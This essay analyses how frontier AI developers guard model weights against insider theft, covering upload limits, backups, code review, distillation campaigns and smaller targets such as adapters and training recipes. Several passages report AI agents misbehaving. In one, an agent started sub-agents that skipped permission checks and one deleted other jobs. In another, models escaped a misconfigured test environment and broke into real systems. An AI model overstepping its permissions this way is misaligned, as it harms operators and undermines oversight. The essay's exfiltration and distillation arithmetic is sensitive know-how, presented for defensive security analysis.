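Backups are larger than the finished model because they also contain working data from training. In a common set-up, each parameter takes 2 bytes for the weight, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for running averages that guide the training, or 14 bytes in all. Companies save these backups regularly so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. Keeping them inside the protected area avoids the upload limit, but if that area is a single building, a fire could destroy every copy. A company that wants a distant copy can encrypt it and store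 the key elsewhere. Schulte's theft of a months-old backup is a good reason to delete old backups and guard the rest as strictly as the live model.

Research access is the hardest problem. Scientists who study how a model works record the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. In a model with 100 layers that each produce 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, one token generates 3.2 MB of data, over a million times as much as the text itself. Recordings from a million tokens take up more space than the weights. Researchers therefore have to analyse the recordings inside the protected area and take out only the results, such as charts and summary figures. Many could do this with fairly good tools, but they could no longer install new software quickly or work on the data from a laptop.

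In February 2026, Anthropic included a more drastic version in a list of possible long-range security projects, now found in its *Previous goals* (2026). This was a trial in which all work with its models, including research and training, would go through controlled interfaces instead of the raw weights. Another possible project was continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles. The company chose two other projects, the check on model outputs and a prototype of its main work under extreme security, with isolated networks.

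In May, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, was running real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and planned to put systems that answer users into isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on matching physical security. Lost productivity is the main argument against isolation, and almost all public discussion of it is guesswork, but the October update unfortunately gives no figures for it.

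Growing traffic makes a tight upload limit hard to maintain. Google's traffic from outside developers roughly doubled between early 2026 and October. A company growing at that rate would have to raise a tight limit several times a year, and perhaps overnight after a popular release, or some customers would get slow answers or none. A limit with plenty of spare capacity would avoid this, but a thief could use that capacity to copy out the weights.

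### Administrators and old exceptions

Each of these workarounds lets someone make an exception. The network's administrators can already make exceptions to a limit set in software.

Anthropic relies partly on code review to restrain insiders. Colleagues check changes to shared code before it goes into use. For code that controls security, some changes need additional reviewers, and each change carries a cryptographic signature that identifies its author. Anthropic says a Claude model also checks proposed changes for mismatches between their stated purpose and actual effect. This suits the threat well, since an insider could label an update as routine maintenance when it raises an upload limit a hundredfold. Research code goes through the process less consistently.

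Automatic tests can also confirm that two machines that aren't supposed to exchange traffic are unable to. A company could test its upload limit the same way, by regularly trying to send more than the cap allows and raising an alarm if the transfer succeeds. If the test ran on the live network, it would also catch a change that someone made by hand without touching the code. A different team from the one that manages the network should control the test, or the same administrator could switch off both the limit and the test. This separation slows repairs, because two people have to be available when a site fails at night.

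A hardware cap removes most of this risk but is hard to adjust. It therefore suits a training site, which needs only a small, steady amount of traffic, much better than a site that serves customers and may need twice the capacity within months. A company could reasonably use a hardware cap at the training site and reviewed software at the site that serves customers.

Exceptions also tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed. In 2025 Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its unfinished tasks, and two failures in its August 2026 report show the risk. According to ai.rud.is, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters against biological misuse for about 50,000 outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, during which they had some 133 million exchanges with the models. The same setting switched off the log of what the filters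 would have caught, so no sign of the problem appeared for eleven months.

In the other case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent a loosely defined task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted many other jobs, which is how the incident was discovered. Anthropic thinks it was a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

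Neither failure involved weights leaving the company, and the second was a gap in the monitoring of AI agents, not necessarily in ordinary security logs. They are still fairly strong evidence that a control can exist on paper without working everywhere. A thief with inside knowledge would look for this kind of forgotten exemption.

An incident outside Anthropic's own systems supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts how a misconfiguration in another company's test environment let Anthropic's models reach the internet and then break into real computer systems. As thezvi points out, nobody noticed until a large review of past records. The servers that hold the weights presumably have much tighter boundaries than a test environment, but a gap in those boundaries would not by itself alert anyone.

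Anthropic wants central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. The plan could shorten the time companies take to read their logs, which has been weeks or months. The records would also be worth stealing, because they would give a very complete picture of how the company builds its models.

### What outsiders can check

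Anthropic holds several security certificates, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which involved outside audits of its controls. Such audits mainly establish that a company has sensible procedures and follows them, so passing one doesn't show that an upload limit is low enough to protect a particular file.

The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew on an unredacted version of the report and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly. Anthropic's report includes the list of ten controls, but it covers harm that a model might cause on its own initiative and expressly excludes cases in which a person's deliberate wrongdoing plays the central part. METR's favourable opinion is therefore hardly evidence about insider theft. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents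 and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

The August risk report had less outside scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review but had not requested one, according to thezvi. The public version also has more redactions. In February, one of the ten controls, the second approval, had a redacted note. In August, ai.rud.is counted redacted caveats on six of the ten, with no indication of which six. Anthropic may have found more weaknesses, or it may have written about them more frankly for internal readers.

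The redactions keep this information from outside attackers but not from staff. Anthropic gives the full version of its roadmap to every full-time employee, and made the redacted parts of its sabotage report available to technical employees generally. This lets staff challenge the company's claims, which is valuable when outsiders can't. But an insider planning a theft may also know more about the weak points than any independent expert who has written about them.

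A developer could give outsiders much better evidence without publishing its limit. It could hire independent testers, give them the access of an ordinary engineer who works with the weights, and have them try to take out a dummy file the size of a real model, over the network and on a portable drive. The useful result would be how much of the file left before anyone noticed.

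## Evidence on smaller targets: distilled models, partial weights, code and methods

A tight cap on outgoing data can force an insider to spend months taking the full weights, but it barely delays the theft of something a hundredth of the size. An insider could instead take a collection of the model's answers, part of the weights, or the code and know-how used to train it. The harm to the company depends on how much of the model's value the smaller item holds.

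### How a model's answers become training data

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models so that they can sell smaller, cheaper versions. It usually works like this:

1. Someone collects prompts that cover the skills the student should learn.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally writing out its reasoning as well.
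3. The student practises predicting each next token of the teacher's answers, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to make those tokens more likely.

The resulting data set is small. Ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at about 4 bytes per token, come to:

10,000,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 40 GB

One million answers of 10,000 tokens each would take up 40 GB before compression, about a fortieth of the download for Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, puts the usual size of distillation data sets at around a million prompts, so 40 GB is a realistic figure for a complete one. A thief who could use 1% of a 0.5 TB daily upload limit would need 8 days to send it, compared with 400 days for a 2 TB model.

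In an older form of distillation, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token, which gives it more information than the one token the teacher picked. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an earlier article by Lambert, points out that customers can't do this because the developers' interfaces don't provide those probabilities.

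An employee might be able to record those probabilities, but the file would no longer be small. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 2 bytes per probability, each output token produces 300 KB. Ten billion tokens would produce 3,000 TB, far more than the weights. Keeping only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, at about 6 bytes each, would still take 1.2 TB.

### The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described

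Rivals can pose as ordinary customers and collect answers on this scale without an insider. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers.

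| Alleged operator | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Disclosed in February 2026 | No separate figure |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Disclosed in February 2026 | Hundreds |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Disclosed in February 2026 | No separate figure |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups |
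| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | More than 1,500 |

Anthropic gives no counts for the other two cases in September. It says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service reselling access to American models. Anthropic also wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba in June. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June in that case. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two totals can't be added.

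Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected.

OpenAI made a similar accusation in a letter to a House of Representatives committee on 12 February. It said that DeepSeek was continuing "to free-ride" on American models and that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). Yusuf Mahmood said in written testimony to the same committee that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese developers of distillation.

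The US government took up the complaint in April. A White House memo quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* referred to tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies and described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how those companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not say it had directed them.

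None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected similar accusations in July. Its spokesperson said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

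Anthropic's evidence is more specific than the ministry's reply suggests. In February the company said it had traced accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But outsiders can't inspect those records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute. It seems likely that Chinese developers collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but it is much less certain how much the answers improved their models.

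An upload limit would not have stopped any of these campaigns, because the answers left the servers as customer traffic. If the exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February averaged 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Interconnects estimates, Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. At 4 bytes each, that is 0.6 to 1.6 TB, so the larger figure is about the size of Kimi K3. (Some of those tokens may be prompts, which travel inward.)

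Access to unreleased models is one thing an insider could offer a rival that the rival can't easily get as a customer. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. thezvi also describes an internal-only Anthropic model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Saved conversations between employees and such a model would give a rival training data that no customer account can provide.

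The other is the model's full reasoning. Many of the campaigns tried to make Claude write out its reasoning, which is better training material than an answer alone. Claude now gives customers only a summary of it. An employee who can read the unsummarised logs bypasses both that defence and the account checks and bans Anthropic uses against suspicious customers.

### How much ability the student gains

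DeepSeek published one of the most encouraging results for distillation in January 2025, using its own R1 reasoning model as the teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, about one-twentieth the size of R1, on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked reasoning. The student solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The gap was wider on graduate-level science questions, where the student scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%.

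DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model without R1's examples, using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training software rewards correct answers. That version scored only 47.0% on AIME, so for a model of that size, training on R1's examples worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested three commercial models as teachers for a much weaker student, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and the harder MATH set.

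| Training given to the student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked answers from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Worked answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Worked answers from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The starting GSM8K score probably understates what the student could already do, which would make the gain look larger than it was. Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model scores about 78%, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to lay out an answer properly. On MATH, training on worked answers added only one to five points over training on the questions and final answers. The student may have been too small to learn harder mathematics from so little training.

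In the same experiments, summaries of the teacher's reasoning helped the student, though less than the full reasoning did. Hiding the full reasoning is therefore a worthwhile but partial defence.

Filtering the answers by subject may not help much either. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers trained teacher models on questions from particular tests, then trained student models on unrelated material from those teachers. Every student improved on GPQA, a science test, even those trained only on number sequences. But hidden triggers that made a teacher refuse requests carried over only weakly when the student learned from the teacher's text, and substantially more when it learned from the teacher's probabilities.

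Anthropic similarly reports that, in its own research, distillation helped a model with biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. It also found significant gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected, though it gives no test scores.

A distilled model isn't equivalent to its teacher. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) tested pairs of Qwen and Llama models and found that distillation brought the student's answers closer in meaning to the teacher's, but software trained to tell the two apart still succeeded some of the time.

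Two researchers argue that distillation matters less to leading developers than the accusations suggest. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls it an efficient way to get a model to start reasoning, but far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Lambert says it is most useful when a developer moves into a new subject, and that a great deal of work remains after this first round of training. Much of that work is reinforcement learning, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts, so a rival can't substitute another model's answers.

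Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. This is relevant to a White House official's claim in July that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, reported in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Lambert thinks Fable 5 is unlikely to have had any effect on K3 because of the timing. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign is mostly about Anthropic's Opus models, which fits his view but doesn't rule out some use of Fable.

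The agencies' word "core" therefore seems too strong for a developer that can already train a model like Kimi K3. Distillation can give such a company a quick start in areas where it lags. Smaller developers have more to gain, as the DeepSeek experiment shows. The complete weights would be much more useful to either kind of developer, because the thief could run the original model immediately and use it to generate unlimited training data, including its full reasoning and all its output probabilities.

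### Training the student on the victim's own chips

An insider could also try to train the student inside the developer's data centre and take out only the finished model. Greenblatt thought this would be very hard to do undetected because it would use many processors for a long time. He also thought it had little advantage over copying the company's code and training a model elsewhere, unless chips were extremely scarce.

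He is probably right about a large student model. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token. A data-centre chip can do about 400 trillion useful calculations per second, so training a 100-billion-parameter student from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would take 1,000 chips nearly six months.

The argument is weaker if the insider starts from an open-weight model. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the 10 billion tokens in the earlier example would take:

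6 × 32 billion × 10 billion ÷ 400 trillion per second = 4.8 million seconds

That is about 1,300 hours on one chip, or less than a day on 64. Generating the answers takes extra computing, but the job could still be as small as an ordinary research experiment. The number of chips in use might not look unusual, so the developer would have to link each training job to an approved project.

The finished student model would take up only 18 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter. Developers also have small distilled models of their own, and these can be very good. Interconnects describes a period when Claude Sonnet outperformed the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from Opus within Anthropic. A company that protects its models according to file size could leave its best one poorly guarded.

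### Fragments of a network

A thief who has most of a model's weights may still not have a working model. Each layer processes the numbers from the layer before it, and the last one turns the result into words. If the thief has only the first 60% of the layers, the calculation stops partway through. Training replacements for the missing layers is possible in principle, but it gets more expensive as more layers are missing.

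A mixture-of-experts model may tolerate missing weights better. A thief who has all the shared parts but is missing some experts can still run the model, though it will do worse on text that needs those experts. Defenders therefore shouldn't assume that an incomplete copy is useless.

Adapters, the small add-ons to a model's weights, are much more useful to a thief than most fragments. A layer might contain a grid of 8,000 by 8,000 numbers, or 64 million in all. To customise it, a developer can train two narrow grids, each 8,000 by 16, multiply them together and add the result to the original. The two grids contain only 256,000 numbers. An adapter with 200 such pairs, at 2 bytes per number, is about 100 MB. Most adapters are between 10 and 200 MB.

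Anyone who has the base model can add a stolen adapter to it and get the customised version. This is a serious risk for an organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that has adapted an open-weight model with private data. An adapter for a closed model is of little use to someone who doesn't have that model. Rinberg estimated that a small research team's use of AI sends out about 0.7 GB a day. A thief who used all of that traffic could take an adapter in between 20 minutes and 7 hours.

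In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small, closed OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20. That layer converts a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores therefore follow a pattern, and with enough of them the researchers could reconstruct the layer, apart from a mathematical transformation that doesn't affect the answers. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo (how many internal numbers each layer passes on) and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

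OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. OpenAI stopped customers from combining two features that the attack needed, one for making chosen tokens more likely and one for reporting token probabilities. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* notes that many interfaces now reveal few or none of these probabilities.

The attack revealed something about the models' design, but not nearly enough to run them. In a trillion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 7,000, the final layer has about 1.1 billion parameters, or 0.1% of the total.

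### Code, training recipes and experimental results

Code and methods are smaller still. Ten million lines of source code take up about 400 MB. A training recipe, which lists the data, the settings and the order of the stages, might fill 50 pages, or 5 MB at the 100 KB per page the U.S. government used in Martin's case. An experimental result may fit in one sentence, such as "this change stopped helping in larger models." An employee can remember that, or a colleague can record it in a meeting, as prosecutors say an engineer at OpenAI tried to do.

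There is a good argument for guarding methods more closely than weights, because a better training method can improve every model a rival builds after the theft, while a stolen model stays as it was when taken. If a stolen method halved the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, a rival could get the result of a $200 million training run, about what Google's Gemini Ultra cost, for $100 million. It would save again on the next model.

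Negative results can be just as valuable. If a developer spent $1 million on each of 50 failed experiments, a one-page list of them could save a rival up to $50 million. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that the organisations with the most computing power made many of the most important advances, including reasoning models and the scaling laws that predict how performance grows with size. A rival with fewer chips can't run as many experiments, so it has more reason to steal the results.

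A rival that steals a training recipe still needs chips to use it. A criminal group without a data centre would gain almost nothing from the recipe, but it could rent a few servers and run a stolen model within days. Even a well-equipped company would need months to adapt the recipe to its own data and hardware, and it would need engineers who understood the reason for each step. Code written to run on thousands of one company's custom chips may not run anywhere else.

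Methods can also spread without theft. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published its own method for training a reasoning model four months later. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, but other developers could learn from the published method whether or not the accusation was true. If rivals would work out a method within four months anyway, keeping it secret preserves a developer's lead for only that long.

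A rival developer with plenty of computing power therefore probably gains more from the methods, especially if its own model is nearly as good. Someone who wants to use the model's abilities right away, such as criminals or states planning cyberattacks, gains more from the weights. That is a strong reason to keep weights under the strictest protection, even if a competitor would prefer the methods. A state that also has its own AI industry would want both.

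### Which thefts need restricted access instead

The sizes in the table are typical figures, and the value of each item depends on what the rival already has.

| Target | Typical size | Value to a rival | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, for comparison | 1–10 TB | The complete model, ready to run | Upload limit and very few people with access |
| Small distilled model | 18 GB for 32 billion parameters at 4.5 bits | Much of the teacher's ability on some tasks | The same access rules as for full weights |
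| Collected answers | 40 GB for 10 billion tokens | A quick start on particular skills | Account checks for customers; restricted access to internal logs |
| Final layer | About 2 GB for a trillion-parameter model | Little beyond a detail of the design | Hiding token probabilities |
| Source code | 400 MB for ten million lines | High if the rival has chips and engineers | Access by project; alerts for bulk copying |
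| Adapter | 10–200 MB | High if the rival has the base model | Restricted access |
| Training recipes and results | Kilobytes to a few megabytes | High if the rival has chips, and lasts for several models | Sharing them with fewer people |

At 5 GB a day, or 1% of a 0.5 TB limit, a thief could send the source code in about two hours and the recipe in a minute and a half. An upload limit low enough to prevent this would also cut off customers. At the same rate, sending a small distilled model or a set of answers would take only four to eight days.

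Inspecting outgoing files and restricting where they can go would help protect code, adapters and saved answers. But even a perfect block on outgoing files wouldn't stop employees from taking methods they remember. The only way to prevent that kind of theft is to let fewer people know the methods.

That is harder than limiting access to weights. In the earlier example of 50 people with access to the weights, a 0.1% chance of theft for each made the overall risk about 5%. If 500 researchers know the training recipe and each has the same chance of passing it on, the risk is much higher:

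1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

A company could divide the recipe among ten groups of 50 researchers. The chance that some part leaks would still be 39%, but one dishonest researcher could reveal only a tenth of it. This would slow research, since people who can't see one another's failed experiments will repeat some of them.
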